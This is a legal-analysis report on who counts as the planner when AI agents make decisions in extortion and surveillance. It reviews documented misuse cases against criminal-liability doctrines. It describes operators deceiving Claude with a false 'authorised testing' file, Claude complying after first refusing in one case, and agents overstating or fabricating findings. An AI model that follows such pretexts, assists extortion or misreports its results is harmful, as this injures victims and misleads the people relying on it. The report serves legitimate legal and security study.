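# Who counts as the planner when an AI agent makes the strategic decisions in a crime

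## The decisions that make up an extortion, and the legal words for guilt

In 2025 an AI agent analysed stolen financial records and worked out what ransom its operator should demand. The agent ran on Claude, a model developed by the American company Anthropic, which described the case in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025).

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little human input. Its operator is the person who sets it to work and gives it instructions, and its provider is the company that develops the model or offers access to it. Criminal law developed on the assumption that every planned crime has a human planner. When an agent has chosen the victim or the amount to demand, that assumption needs to be re-examined. So do the methods investigators use to trace offenders and the expectation that the prospect of punishment will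 deter them, because both rest on the same assumption.

Extortion is useful to study here because so much of it consists of choices. English law calls it blackmail. The Sentencing Council (2025), which writes sentencing guidelines for courts in England and Wales, says blackmail is generally a demand for money or other property, coupled with threats.

### Seven decisions and the work around them

Imagine a bookkeeper working out her notice at a small firm. For one more week she has a key to the room that holds the accounts of a dozen restaurants, and she knows that some of them hide takings from the tax office. If she turns to extortion, she has to settle:

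- whether to do it at all, or hand back the key and leave;
- whom to target: the restaurant with the most to hide, say, or the one whose owner is about to sell;
- what to take from the files, since one damning ledger may serve her better than a boxful of invoices;
- what to threaten, whether a letter to the tax office or a word to the owner's business partner;
- how much to ask;
- how to bargain if the owner pleads poverty, offers half or wants another week;
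- when to stop, which may mean after a first payment, after a flat refusal, or never.

These are the strategic decisions of the crime. Together they determine who suffers, how badly and for how long. Opening the room after hours, copying the pages and sending an untraceable letter are technical work. That work may take great skill, and the extortion fails without it, but a person could do all of it well without knowing the sum demanded. In an extortion over a computer network, the technical work is breaking in, finding the data and copying it out.

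The line between strategic and tactical decisions is not always clear. Choosing what to take is strategic when the bookkeeper picks the ledger that will frighten the owner most, but she makes hardly any choice when she sweeps a whole shelf into a bag. Anthropic did not separate the two kinds of decision either. Its phrase "tactical and strategic decisions" covers both how to get into a network and how to word the demand.

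Someone who delegates a task has already decided what should happen and leaves another person to carry it out. Delegating a decision leaves that choice to the other person as well. If the bookkeeper tells her nephew to write to a named restaurant and ask for £5,000, she has given him a task. If she tells him to get as much money as he can from whichever owner seems easiest to pressure, he chooses the victim and the amount.

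People already instruct AI agents in this open-ended way for lawful purposes. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a person who tells an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent chooses the destination, searches for somewhere to stay, takes account of the budget and books the travel, so the traveller may have decided little more than to go on holiday.

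Many arrangements lie in between. An operator may set a maximum price, pick a victim from the agent's shortlist, or approve a recommended figure after a glance. They can also give the agent the technical work but keep the decisions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers notable misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the technical steps, while people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

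### An act and a state of mind

Most offences require both a prohibited act (*actus reus*) and a particular state of mind, or mental element (*mens rea*). Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a January 2026 guide for practitioners by the lawyers Josh Geltzer and Jeff Habenicht, gives the usual reason for requiring a mental element. Criminal punishment can be severe, so societies mostly reserve it for people who did wrong deliberately, not those who did harm by accident. Strict liability offences are exceptions that require only the act.

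American lawyers take their definitions of the mental element largely from the *Model Penal Code*. Open Casebook's *The Model Penal Code's Answer* explains that the Code is a model, not law, and that many legislatures have adopted it in whole or in part. The Code distinguishes four states of mind.

A person acts with purpose when they are trying to bring about the result. For example, a boy acts with purpose if he throws a stone at a greenhouse because he wants to hear the glass break.

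A person causes a result knowingly if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow from their conduct, whether or not they want it. Suppose a man cuts down a tree that leans over his neighbour's fence. He only wants more light in his kitchen, but he is aware that the tree is practically certain to crush the fence, so he destroys the fence knowingly.

A person is reckless when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. For example, a driver late for work is reckless if they overtake on a blind bend knowing that something may be coming the other way.

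Negligence requires no awareness of the risk. The person should have noticed a risk of that size, and failing to notice it falls grossly short of reasonable care. A cook who leaves a pan of oil on a lit stove and goes upstairs for a bath, without thinking of fire, is negligent.

The four states are ranked, and proof of a higher one satisfies a requirement for a lower one. Proof of purpose, for example, is enough for an offence that requires only knowledge. If a statute names no mental element, the Code requires at least recklessness. Someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it does not exist. A court applying the Code must find the required state of mind for each material element of the offence, so it may have to decide separately what a defendant wanted and what they knew about the circumstances. English courts use many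 of the same words, though not always with the Code's definitions.

All this assumes that the court knows whose mind to examine. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) asks whether a court should evaluate the human's mental state or the model's when a human tries to shed responsibility by leaving a controversial decision to an AI. The Law Commission says that under the present law of England and Wales, the test is whether the relevant person had the required knowledge, and the state of the AI system is irrelevant.

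### Principal offenders, accessories and innocent agents

When several people take part in a crime, the law classifies them by what each did and what each had in mind. *Secondary Liability*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, defines a principal offender as someone who performs or causes the prohibited act with the required mental element. An accessory helps or encourages the principal without being one. In the guidance's example of a burglary, the man who enters the house and steals is the principal, and the friend who drives him there and keeps watch, knowing what he is about to do, is an accessory. If two people enter the house together and both steal, they are joint principals.

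Accessory liability also requires a mental element. In English law, the accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime and must know the facts that make it criminal. American law, as Just Security summarises it, typically requires an affirmative act done with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed, so merely knowing what someone else is doing is not enough. The help or encouragement can be slight. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, cites the English appeal case of *R v Gianetto*, in which the court gave the example of a husband who hears that another man intends to kill his wife and provides sufficient encouragement by replying "oh goody".

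An accessory can be guilty only if somebody else commits the offence they helped with. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) calls this dependence "parasitic". Prosecutors do not always have to identify the person who committed the offence, known as the principal, and the Crown Prosecution Service notes that this is sometimes impossible, but there must have been one.

An innocent agent is a person without the required mental element through whom someone else commits an offence. The term long predates computing, and the "agent" is traditionally a human being. Suppose the bookkeeper seals her demand in an envelope and sends her nephew to deliver it, telling him it is an invoice. He commits no crime because he doesn't know he is carrying a blackmail letter. She is the principal, just as if she had delivered it herself. Young children and people who lack the mental capacity to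 form a guilty intent are the standard examples, and *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) adds animals.

### What planning does to guilt and to the sentence

These categories allow a court to convict a planner who never touches the stolen goods or goes near the victim. Under English law, someone who supplies a weapon for a robbery and stays at home is liable for the robbery as an accessory, and a court can punish an accessory as if he were the principal. Krook observes that the mastermind of heist films is, in English law, an "accessory before the fact", or sometimes a conspirator, meaning a party to an agreement to commit the crime. If the people who carry out the act are innocent agents, the absent planner becomes the principal. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code* (2011) has the same effect in federal law, because it makes anyone who wilfully causes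 an act that would be a federal offence if they did it themselves punishable as a principal.

Planning also tends to lengthen the sentence. The Sentencing Council's *Blackmail* (2025), the guideline in force in England and Wales since April 2025, lists "sophisticated planning" as a mark of high culpability. For the most serious category of harm, a judge starts from six years' custody where culpability is high, four where it is medium and two where it is lower. The maximum for the offence is fourteen years.

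The same guideline covers several of the bookkeeper's other decisions. Deliberately choosing a particularly vulnerable victim points to high culpability, and so does repeating or prolonging the conduct over a substantial period, as an offender does by deciding to stop late. The amount demanded also matters, because the loss it represents, or would represent if the victim paid, helps set the category of harm. An English judge sentencing a blackmailer therefore considers, in large part, who made which decisions.

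American federal courts reach a similar result by assigning each offence a level, with higher levels leading to longer recommended sentences. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Aggravating and Mitigating Role Adjustments* (2025) sets out the increases for people who ran the criminal activity: four levels for an organiser or leader if the activity had at least five participants or was otherwise extensive, three for a manager or supervisor of such activity, and two for any of these roles in smaller activity. Only people who are criminally responsible count as participants. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's guidelines manual (2013) directs courts to identify leaders by factors such as decision-making authority, the degree of participation in planning, the recruitment of accomplices and the claim to a larger share of the proceeds; a title such as "boss" is not decisive.

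### Finding the offender and answering for the act

Attribution, which is easily confused with imputation, is the factual work of finding out who was behind an act. Investigators at Anthropic did this when they tied one set of intrusions to Russian espionage, partly from an operator's language, methods and choice of targets. Imputation is a legal step in which a court treats conduct as a person's own even though someone or something else carried it out.

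Companies are the familiar example of imputation, because a company can act only through its employees. In *New York Central* (1909), the US Supreme Court upheld the prosecution of a railway over illegal rebates to favoured shippers, rejecting the argument that a corporation should not answer criminally for the acts of individual employees. Just Security treats the case as the foundation of corporate guilt in America. Lawyers often use "attribution" for this step too. The Law Commission, for example, writes of a person's actions and state of mind being "attributed" to a company, which this report calls imputation.

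Either attribution or legal responsibility can be clear while the other is uncertain. The logs on a seized laptop may show beyond doubt which operator launched an agent and what he typed, but it may still be unclear whether the law should treat the agent's choice of victim as the operator's. In another case, a court may have no doubt that the operator would answer for everything the agent did, but the police may have no idea who he is.

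No legal system now treats an AI agent as a person who can be guilty of a crime. The Law Commission explains that AI systems have no separate legal personality in England and Wales, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. A draft statement on civil liability from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, on which Pinsent Masons commented in early 2026, rests on the same premise. In the *Model Penal Code*, "person" covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations. A legal system can extend guilt beyond human beings, as the treatment of corporations shows. The Law Commission discusses giving AI some form of legal personality, but describes this as a potentially radical reform for which current AI systems may not be advanced enough.

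Lawyers and scholars disagree about who the planner is, and their views fall into three groups. The first treats the operator as the planner and the agent as a tool. On this view, the involvement of AI leaves the analysis of guilt essentially unchanged, as Just Security says of ordinary users. The second, held by Krook among others, is that there is a liability gap, where a criminal harm occurs but no one meets the conditions for guilt. The third would let the agent's own conduct count in law. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* suggests using that conduct as evidence of what the person behind the agent intended. One of the models proposed by the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, would instead use it as grounds for holding the AI system itself liable.

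## What the documented cases show about who decided what

How much these three views differ in practice depends on how much agents have taken over the planning. Since mid-2025, AI companies and security firms have described several operations in which an agent made, or seemed to make, at least one of the seven decisions in an extortion. Some of these operations were extortions, and others were espionage or surveillance, where nobody demands money but somebody still has to choose the victims.

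Each company saw only part of the attack it describes. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) notes that the company can see only how people use Claude. It cannot see what an operator does with other tools or decides away from the keyboard. The security firm Sysdig, which investigated an attack known as JadePuffer, captured the code an agent ran against the victim but had no access to the operator's instructions. Sysdig also sells protection against such attacks, so its boldest claims deserve some caution.

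### GTG-2002: extortion with a standing instruction file

The agent that worked out ransoms from stolen financial records was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The operator used it to steal data and then threatened to publish the data. Anthropic calls the operation GTG-2002, where GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for people it catches misusing AI. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the operation had potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

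Nothing suggests that the agent came up with the idea of extortion. The operator also wrote a file of standing instructions, which the agent consulted throughout. In it, the operator listed preferred methods, explained how to prioritise targets and falsely claimed that the work was authorised security testing. Anthropic calls the file "simply a preferential guide" and maintains that the agent still made strategic decisions of its own.

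The agent found the victims by scanning thousands of internet-facing systems for weaknesses, and it sorted the results by country and type of technology. Anthropic describes the targeting as opportunistic. This is close to the bookkeeper telling her nephew to pick whichever owner seems easiest to pressure, except that she has also told him what kind of restaurant she prefers. Anthropic doesn't say who chose the final targets from the results.

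The agent's part in the pricing is clearer. It worked out suitable ransoms and wrote what Anthropic calls "profit plans", which set out several ways to make money from the same victim: blackmailing the organisation, selling its data to other criminals, or extorting the individuals whose details were in the files. It also wrote the ransom notes, which included the victim's exact financial figures and number of employees, threats tailored to its industry's regulations, and deadlines of 48 to 72 hours with penalties that rose over time. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, according to the detailed part of Anthropic's account, although its summary mentions demands above $500,000.

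Outsiders can't verify most of Anthropic's account. Anthropic published several documents alongside it, including a ransom note, a profit plan and a report with negotiation advice, but labels all of them as simulated. They illustrate the kind of material the agent produced but can't prove what it wrote about any particular victim or what the operator did with it.

If the simulated documents are faithful to the originals, they also complicate Anthropic's claim about who decided. The profit plan compares four options, estimates the chance that direct extortion will succeed, and recommends starting with the organisation itself. An adviser prepares this kind of document for someone else to make the choice. The operator may have accepted every recommendation without considering it, in which case the agent effectively made the decisions, or may have overruled some of them. A simulated summary of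 one working session also lists abandoned targets but doesn't indicate whether the operator or the agent chose to drop them.

Anthropic reports even less about the bargaining. Each ransom note gave the victim a contact address, but Anthropic does not say who answered the messages, whether anyone lowered a demand, or whether any victim paid.

Three months later, Anthropic gave more weight to the human role, writing that people had remained "very much in the loop" in the earlier case. That is compatible with its first account if the operator directed the work step by step while relying on the agent's answers about victims and amounts. But it rules out the possibility that someone launched an agent and returned only to collect the money.

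### GTG-1002: people choose the targets and approve the attacks

Anthropic was drawing a contrast with GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group whose campaign it detected in mid-September 2025. The group was spying and demanded no money, so the case offers no evidence on pricing or bargaining. But Anthropic describes the division of labour between people and agent more precisely in this case than in any of its extortion cases.

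People entered roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Software built by the group then broke each attack into small tasks and assigned them to several instances of Claude. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work on its own, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

After choosing a target, the operators stepped in at a few points. They approved the move from surveying a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords to get further into the network, and made the final decisions about which data to take and keep. These interventions were short. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, the agent spent two to six hours extracting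 and sorting the contents of a database, and human review took five to twenty minutes.

The 80 to 90 per cent figure is the AI's share of the work, but the people in GTG-1002 made most of the strategic decisions.

Inside a victim's network, though, the agent decided which systems to explore and which information was valuable, so when the operators approved the final haul, they were approving the agent's selection. Ten minutes may have been enough for a careful check, or the approval may have been a formality. The group had good reason to be careful, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work.

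### JadePuffer: an agent from break-in to ransom note

In July 2026 Sysdig announced what looked like a much purer case. In *JADEPUFFER* (2026), Michael Clark, who directs Sysdig's threat research, described a late-June attack as the first documented case of "agentic ransomware". Ransomware normally encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can charge for the key. Clark wrote that a language model had driven this extortion "end-to-end".

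The agent broke into one server, searched it for passwords and then attacked a second one that held the victim's working databases. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It ran more than 600 separate pieces of code during the attack. When a login failed, it found the cause and fixed it within 31 seconds, which Clark considers too fast for a person. The agent also explained its reasons in comments in its code. One comment described the databases it was about to delete as "High-ROI" (high return on investment), so it seems to have ranked the victim's data by value before destroying it.

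But a human set up the operation, supplied its servers and "chose a victim", Clark explained in CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*. The agent also logged in to the database with an administrator's password that it had not found on the victim's systems, which suggests that a person had obtained it earlier. ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* includes the same clarification. "End-to-end" therefore covers the attack from the break-in to the ransom note, but not the choice of victim.

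The attack was badly flawed as extortion. The agent generated a random encryption key, printed it once and never stored or sent it, so Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. In another comment, the agent claimed to have already backed up the databases to a separate server, but Clark found no evidence of a backup. The ransom note, as it appears in the code he published, gives a Bitcoin address and an email address but no sum.

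It is unclear even whether the operator chose the Bitcoin address. The address is the standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over the years, and the operator may control it. Clark could not tell which, because he had never seen the agent's instructions. If the model reproduced the address from its training data, a victim who paid would have sent the money to someone with no part in the crime.

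Nobody has found a price, so it is hard to say who set it. It is also unclear whether the operator wanted to destroy the data or asked for a workable extortion and got a botched one. ZeroFox, another security firm, judged that the code autonomous agents produce is still unreliable and likely to generate "operationally broken" demands. Brandefense (2026) adds that the whole account of JadePuffer rests on one company's research.

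The attacker came back in July with better tools. In *JADEPUFFER evolves*, Clark (2026) linked the two attacks through the email address in the ransom notes. The new ransomware locked its encryption key so that anyone with the matching private key could restore the files, which gave victims a reason to consider paying. The note gave them seven days to email for payment instructions. Again it named no sum, so the price would have come from the person or AI that answered the email. Clark thinks the changes are consistent with an operator investing in reusable tools between attacks.

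### The cases of 2026 in which an agent chose or ranked people

The clearest examples of agents selecting victims come from state surveillance. Several are hard to reconcile with the general finding in Anthropic's September 2026 report that people still set the targets and decide how to profit from the results.

One case concerns GTG-34007, Anthropic's label for a unit associated with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. The unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets. Anthropic writes in one passage that the automated analysis named 39 accounts belonging to members of the Iranian opposition and diaspora, and in another that the unit selected those accounts for monitoring. Both may be true, if the unit adopted the list that the analysis produced.

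The same ambiguity is more serious in GTG-14021, a group of operations linked to Chinese police and state security bodies. Claude first refused to produce a report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest, but complied after further prompting. The resulting guidance named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean intercepting their petitions, summoning them for coercive questioning or watching their movements. Anthropic says in one place that a police academy student identified the ten, and in another that Claude produced the guidance naming them. It is therefore unclear whether Claude chose the victims or only sorted people the student had already picked.

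In GTG-14010, Claude ranked potential informants and a human operator acted on the ranking. The operator, who was aligned with the Chinese government, wanted informants with access to Uyghur units in the Syrian army. Claude worked through conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, profiled people who might be vulnerable because of money trouble, separation from their families or disillusionment, and scored candidates by how approachable they seemed. It then drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, which the operator didn't speak, and gave advice during the conversations. The operator offered to pay some of the targets for information. Of the cases Anthropic describes, this one comes closest to an agent helping with live bargaining, although the bargaining was over recruitment.

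Target lists can also grow without anyone adding a name. In GTG-10007, an espionage operation by Chinese speakers, the operators told the agent which sectors to scan, and the findings of each round expanded the set of targets for the next. The operators may therefore not have heard of a particular organisation before the scan reached it. The operation targeted roughly fifty organisations, and the operators concentrated their hands-on efforts on victims inside China.

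Anthropic also found people using Claude to write targeting software for weapons. A group of Russian freelancers designed a drone swarm in which an onboard model could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. Claude helped build the system, but a different model would have made those decisions, and the group had tested it only in simulations and on electronic hardware.

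The same report gives limited detail about who made the decisions in its extortion cases. GTG-50014 covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it. The affiliates often gave the AI a general goal, such as retrieving data from a broad set of targets, and left the specifics to it, sometimes without understanding the systems they were stealing from. Many victims were organisations whose passwords or access keys had turned up in an automated search. One operator downloaded 1.8 million mobile apps to look for such credentials. The affiliates posted material stolen from a technology provider on a public website to pressure it into paying, but Anthropic does not report who decided how much to demand.

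It also does not explain the price in GTG-50020, where a Russian-speaking actor sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million from the victim or from buyers on criminal forums for about 26 gigabytes of stolen data. The operator kept a separate file for each target that defined what the agents were to attack.

An operation could be serious without heavy use of agents. Anthropic notes that a human directed every step of the operations behind several of the worst intrusions it found.

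### Global Group's negotiator

Public evidence about the decisions in an extortion is thinnest for bargaining. The best-known claim of AI bargaining concerns Global Group, a ransomware service that appeared in June 2025. Such services supply software and a negotiation website to affiliates, the criminals who carry out the attacks. The original research, *GLOBAL GROUP* (Büyükkaya, 2025) from the security firm EclecticIQ, refers to "AI Driven Negotiation" in its full title.

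According to CyberInsider's account of that research, someone using the name "$$$" began promoting the service on a criminal forum on 2 June. The group claimed nine victims in its first five days and listed 17 by 14 July, including healthcare providers in the United States and Australia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Group Uses AI Chatbot to Intensify Pressure on Victims*, which draws on a separate investigation by Picus Security, describes chatbots in the negotiation panel that automated communication and put psychological pressure on victims. Cybersecurity Help's *New ransomware outfit GLOBAL GROUP emerges as rebrand of BlackLock operation* explains that the chatbots also helped affiliates who did not speak English to demand seven-figure sums.

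A chatbot can do all of this without deciding anything about the money. An affiliate may set the opening demand and the lowest acceptable offer, leaving the chatbot to choose only the words. The chatbot is bargaining only if it can offer a discount or extend the deadline on its own judgement. These descriptions fit either arrangement. It is also unclear how many of the 17 victims dealt with the chatbot, and a new service trying to attract affiliates has a strong incentive to exaggerate what its tools can do.

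The evidence is firmer that AI can sustain persuasive conversations with victims on a large scale. In April 2026 Anthropic found a Chinese app studio running dating apps with more than 4,700 AI personas. Over two weeks the personas sent about 2.36 million messages and held conversations with at least 25,000 people, who believed they were talking to humans. But the studio had scripted these conversations, instructing the personas to follow a fixed sequence of stages and never to admit that they were automated. Users paid by buying coins in the app, so the personas had no price to negotiate.

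### The FBI's warning and the lack of court findings

By the end of 2026, attacks that needed little human handling were common enough for the FBI to issue a public warning. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, describes "largely automated" attacks around the world since at least October. (A Trump administration executive order requires the agency to call AI "super intelligence".) Many of the attackers used ARTEX, an open-source tool made for testing network security. The announcement covers intrusions from the first survey of a network to the theft of data, which in an extortion would come before the demand and the bargaining.

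People still pick the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarises press coverage of the warning.

A criminal court could settle some of the questions that the companies leave open. Prosecutors can seize an operator's computer, call witnesses and put the full record of an agent's instructions in evidence, and the defence can challenge all of it. Anthropic's reports on GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 both end with banned accounts and information passed to partners or the authorities, and neither mentions a prosecution. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI announced no arrests or charges over the attacks in its warning and did not identify those responsible. The public therefore still relies on the companies' and agencies' own reading of the evidence about who decided what in these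 cases, and their published accounts mention no defendant who has had the chance to dispute it.

The table sets out the decisions case by case. "Unclear" means the published accounts do not settle the point. The accounts do not establish that an agent did all three of choosing the victim, setting the price and bargaining in any one case. The best evidence of an agent shaping an extortion remains the pricing in GTG-2002.

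| Case | Who chose the target | Who set the price | Who bargained | What the human kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, extortion (2025) | Agent found victims by scanning; operator supplied the priorities; final pick unclear | Agent worked out the amounts; operator's approval unclear | Unclear; agent wrote the ransom notes | The aim, the standing instructions and overall direction |
| GTG-1002, espionage (2025) | People | No price | No bargaining | Targets, approval of attacks, final say over the data |
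| Global Group, ransomware service (2025) | Presumably the affiliates | Unclear | Chatbot handled messages; its power over the sum is unclear | The attacks, and perhaps the terms |
| JadePuffer, ransomware (2026) | A person chose the victim; agent chose which databases to destroy | No sum in the ransom notes | Unclear | The victim, the servers and probably the database password |
| GTG-34007, surveillance (2026) | Claude's analysis named 39 accounts; the unit adopted or selected them | No price | No bargaining | The purpose and the material to analyse |
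| GTG-14021, surveillance (2026) | Unclear: a police academy student or the agent | No price | No bargaining | The purpose and any action against the ten people |
| GTG-14010, recruitment of informants (2026) | Agent scored candidates; operator approached them | Unclear who set the payments on offer | Operator, with the agent's drafts and live advice | The aim and the conversations |
| GTG-10007, espionage (2026) | People chose the sectors; automated scans widened the list | No price | No bargaining | The starting scope and some hands-on intrusion |
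| GTG-50014, extortion (2026) | Often automated searches for exposed passwords and keys | Unclear | Unclear | General goals |
| GTG-50020, extortion or sale of data (2026) | Operator, through a file for each target | Unclear | Unclear | The aim and the limits of each attack |
| Attacks in the FBI's warning (2026) | People | Unclear | Unclear | Choice of targets and supervision |

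## The view that the operator is the planner and the agent a tool

Suppose the police find the operator behind GTG-2002, and he tells the court that Claude found the victims, worked out the ransoms and wrote the notes. On the tool view, he would be no less guilty even if all of this were true. He decided to commit extortion. He wrote the instruction file, started the agent and could have stopped it, and he presumably meant to keep the money. The agent had no use for money and no grudge against the victims. The crime would not have happened without him, but he could have committed it without the agent by hiring someone or by doing the work himself, more slowly.

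The view also keeps attention on someone the police can arrest. In *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, complains that many second-hand reports on JadePuffer discuss only the language model and leave out the operator. He says this risks blaming AI for what people did with it.

Just Security compares the help of an AI system with that of a human accomplice, whose involvement does not make the principal any less guilty. The comparison is limited, because a human accomplice who chose the victim and set the price might be the ringleader. The tool view therefore has to depend on the agent being unable to answer for a crime, which leaves the person who used it responsible for whatever it contributed, however large that contribution was.

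Lawyers can reach that result by treating the AI agent as a tool, in which case the operator commits the offence directly, or by treating it like an innocent agent and imputing its conduct to the operator.

### Committing the offence directly

A man who schedules an email for six in the morning sends it, even if he is asleep at six. In the same way, an operator who launches an agent arguably does whatever the agent then does on his instructions. The *Model Penal Code* defines an act as a bodily movement, according to Open Casebook's *Appendix*. In a crime carried out by an agent, the operator's only bodily movement may be some typing, and everything else is a consequence of it.

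This reasoning works well for offences defined by their results. Someone who sets a deadly trap, for example, causes the death of anyone it kills. Extortion is harder to fit because the statutes define it by conduct, such as making a demand or sending a threat. The court has to find that the demand was the operator's, not just that something he did caused it to reach the victim.

The American federal rule that makes an absent planner a principal largely solves this problem. The rule, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b) in the United States Code's *Principals* (2011), covers anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be an offence if "directly performed by him or another". It doesn't specify who or what must carry out the act. If it would have been a crime for a human being to send this ransom note, whoever wilfully caused it to be sent is punishable, whether a clerk or a program sent it.

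According to the notes to the 1948 revision of the federal code, the provision covers someone who sets an illegal enterprise in motion and leaves an essential step to "an innocent agent or instrumentality". Congress added "willfully" and "or another" in 1951, according to Justia's *2002 US Code* (2002). "Willfully" is an important limit, because an operator who asked for an honest security test, but whose agent committed extortion instead, has caused the ransom note without doing so willfully.

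### The innocent agent and the word "person"

The *Model Penal Code* has a similar rule with narrower wording. Under § 2.06(2)(a), a defendant with the required mental element is legally accountable for another's conduct if "he causes an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in such conduct". The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Liability for conduct of another; complicity* uses the same words. The rule requires a person to carry out the act, and the Code's definition of "person" excludes AI agents. A court could read the word more broadly, but courts usually resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

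The reasoning behind the rule fits AI agents better than its wording does. Hawaii has adopted almost the same text, and the official commentary in the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Liability for conduct of another* explains that the law joins the defendant's state of mind to the conduct he caused someone else to perform. With an AI agent, the operator would supply the intent and the agent the conduct. Lawyers even describe human go-betweens as things. A chapter summary from Oxford University Press says that someone who sends a letter bomb through an unknowing postman uses another person "as a tool". The wording of the American rule covers the postman but not an AI agent, even though the agent is much closer to being a tool.

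English judges developed the doctrine of innocent agency through cases, so no statutory definition of "person" restricts it. The Australian Attorney-General's Department guide *Innocent agency* recounts the nineteenth-century English case of *Michael*. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse a vial of poison, told her it was medicine and asked her to give it to the baby. The nurse did not, but the nurse's five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The law treats the boy's act as the mother's, which makes her guilty of murder. It made no difference that she had not planned for the boy to give the poison, although she had chosen the victim herself.

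The best-known modern authority is *Regina v Cogan and Another*, a 1975 rape case usually called *Cogan and Leak*. Leak persuaded Cogan to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent. Cogan believed that she did, which was then a defence even though the belief was unreasonable. The Court of Appeal nevertheless upheld Leak's conviction because he had intended the act to happen without his wife's consent and had used Cogan's body as "the instrument".

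The court upheld a conviction for aiding and abetting, which is an odd label when the man who performed the act was not guilty. Williams (1992), in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, argues that innocent agency makes the instigator the perpetrator, rather than an accessory to an act that was not a crime. The distinction matters here because accessory liability normally requires a guilty principal, and an AI agent cannot be one. If the operator is the perpetrator, the prosecution does not have to prove anyone else guilty.

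Australia's federal code rejects the result in *Cogan and Leak* for a different reason. It imputes another person's conduct to a defendant only if the defendant would have committed an offence by engaging in that conduct himself, and under the law in 1975 a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. This limit would not help an extortionist, since anyone can commit extortion. But the Australian rule also requires the "conduct of another person", so it raises the same difficulty with AI agents as the *Model Penal Code* does.

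### Control over the act in German law

Section 25 of the German Criminal Code, as translated in the University of Nottingham's *Individual criminal responsibility*, makes anyone who commits an offence "himself or through another" liable as a principal.

German lawyers decide who counts as a principal by asking who had control over the act (*Tatherrschaft*). Claus Roxin, who gave the test its modern form in the 1960s, looked for the central figure in the crime, the person who controlled the course of events. Someone can have this control by carrying out the act personally, by sharing in it through an essential contribution, or by dominating the person who carries it out. Koch (2008) divides domination into control through error, coercion and organisation. The mother in *Michael* had control through error because she lied about the vial. In control through organisation, the head of an apparatus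 can count on subordinates to carry out the order because any who refuse can be replaced.

Two of the three resemble what an operator does, but coercion has no obvious counterpart. The GTG-2002 operator falsely told the agent that the work was authorised security testing. A human assistant told the same lie might have broken into networks in good faith, at least until asked to write ransom notes. An operator can also replace an agent that refuses, by opening a new session or switching to another model, more easily than a crime boss can replace a subordinate.

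But most German lawyers understand "another" to mean a human being. The *Übersicht*, a teaching summary from the Institut für Kriminologie und Wirtschaftsstrafrecht in Freiburg, defines the indirect perpetrator as someone who has a "human tool" act for him. Teichmann (2026), in *„Mittelbare Täterschaft“ durch kompromittierte Systeme*, considers attackers who use infected computers, botnets (networks of hijacked machines) and automated scripts. Teichmann concludes that saying they act "through" these systems ignores how the law has built indirect perpetration around persons.

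If the same reasoning applies to AI agents, a German court would have to ask whether the operator committed the offence himself, and the control test for that is demanding. An operator who directs the work step by step, as Anthropic later implied the GTG-2002 operator did, clearly has control. An operator who starts an agent and checks on it once a week can still stop it, but it is harder to argue that he controls the course of events.

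### Who makes the demand in GTG-2002

Two American statutes fit the case. Part of the federal computer crime law, 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(7), makes it an offence to transmit certain threats or demands across state or national borders with intent to extort money or anything else of value. It covers threats to breach the confidentiality of information taken from a computer without authorisation, such as GTG-2002's threats to publish stolen data. The older extortion statute, § 875(d), covers threats to injure someone's property or reputation, and publishing a hospital's patient records damages its reputation. The maximum sentence for a first offence is five years under § 1030(a)(7) and two under § 875(d).

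Both statutes require a threat, a transmission and an intent to extort. The agent wrote the threats, but neither statute requires the defendant to have composed the message. If the agent also sent the threats, § 2(b) can make the operator liable for the transmission he wilfully caused. The operator must himself have intended to extort, which he did if he set out to take data and extort its owners. The prosecution would have more to prove if he had only told the agent to make money from the files, because one of the agent's profit plans also included selling the data to other criminals.

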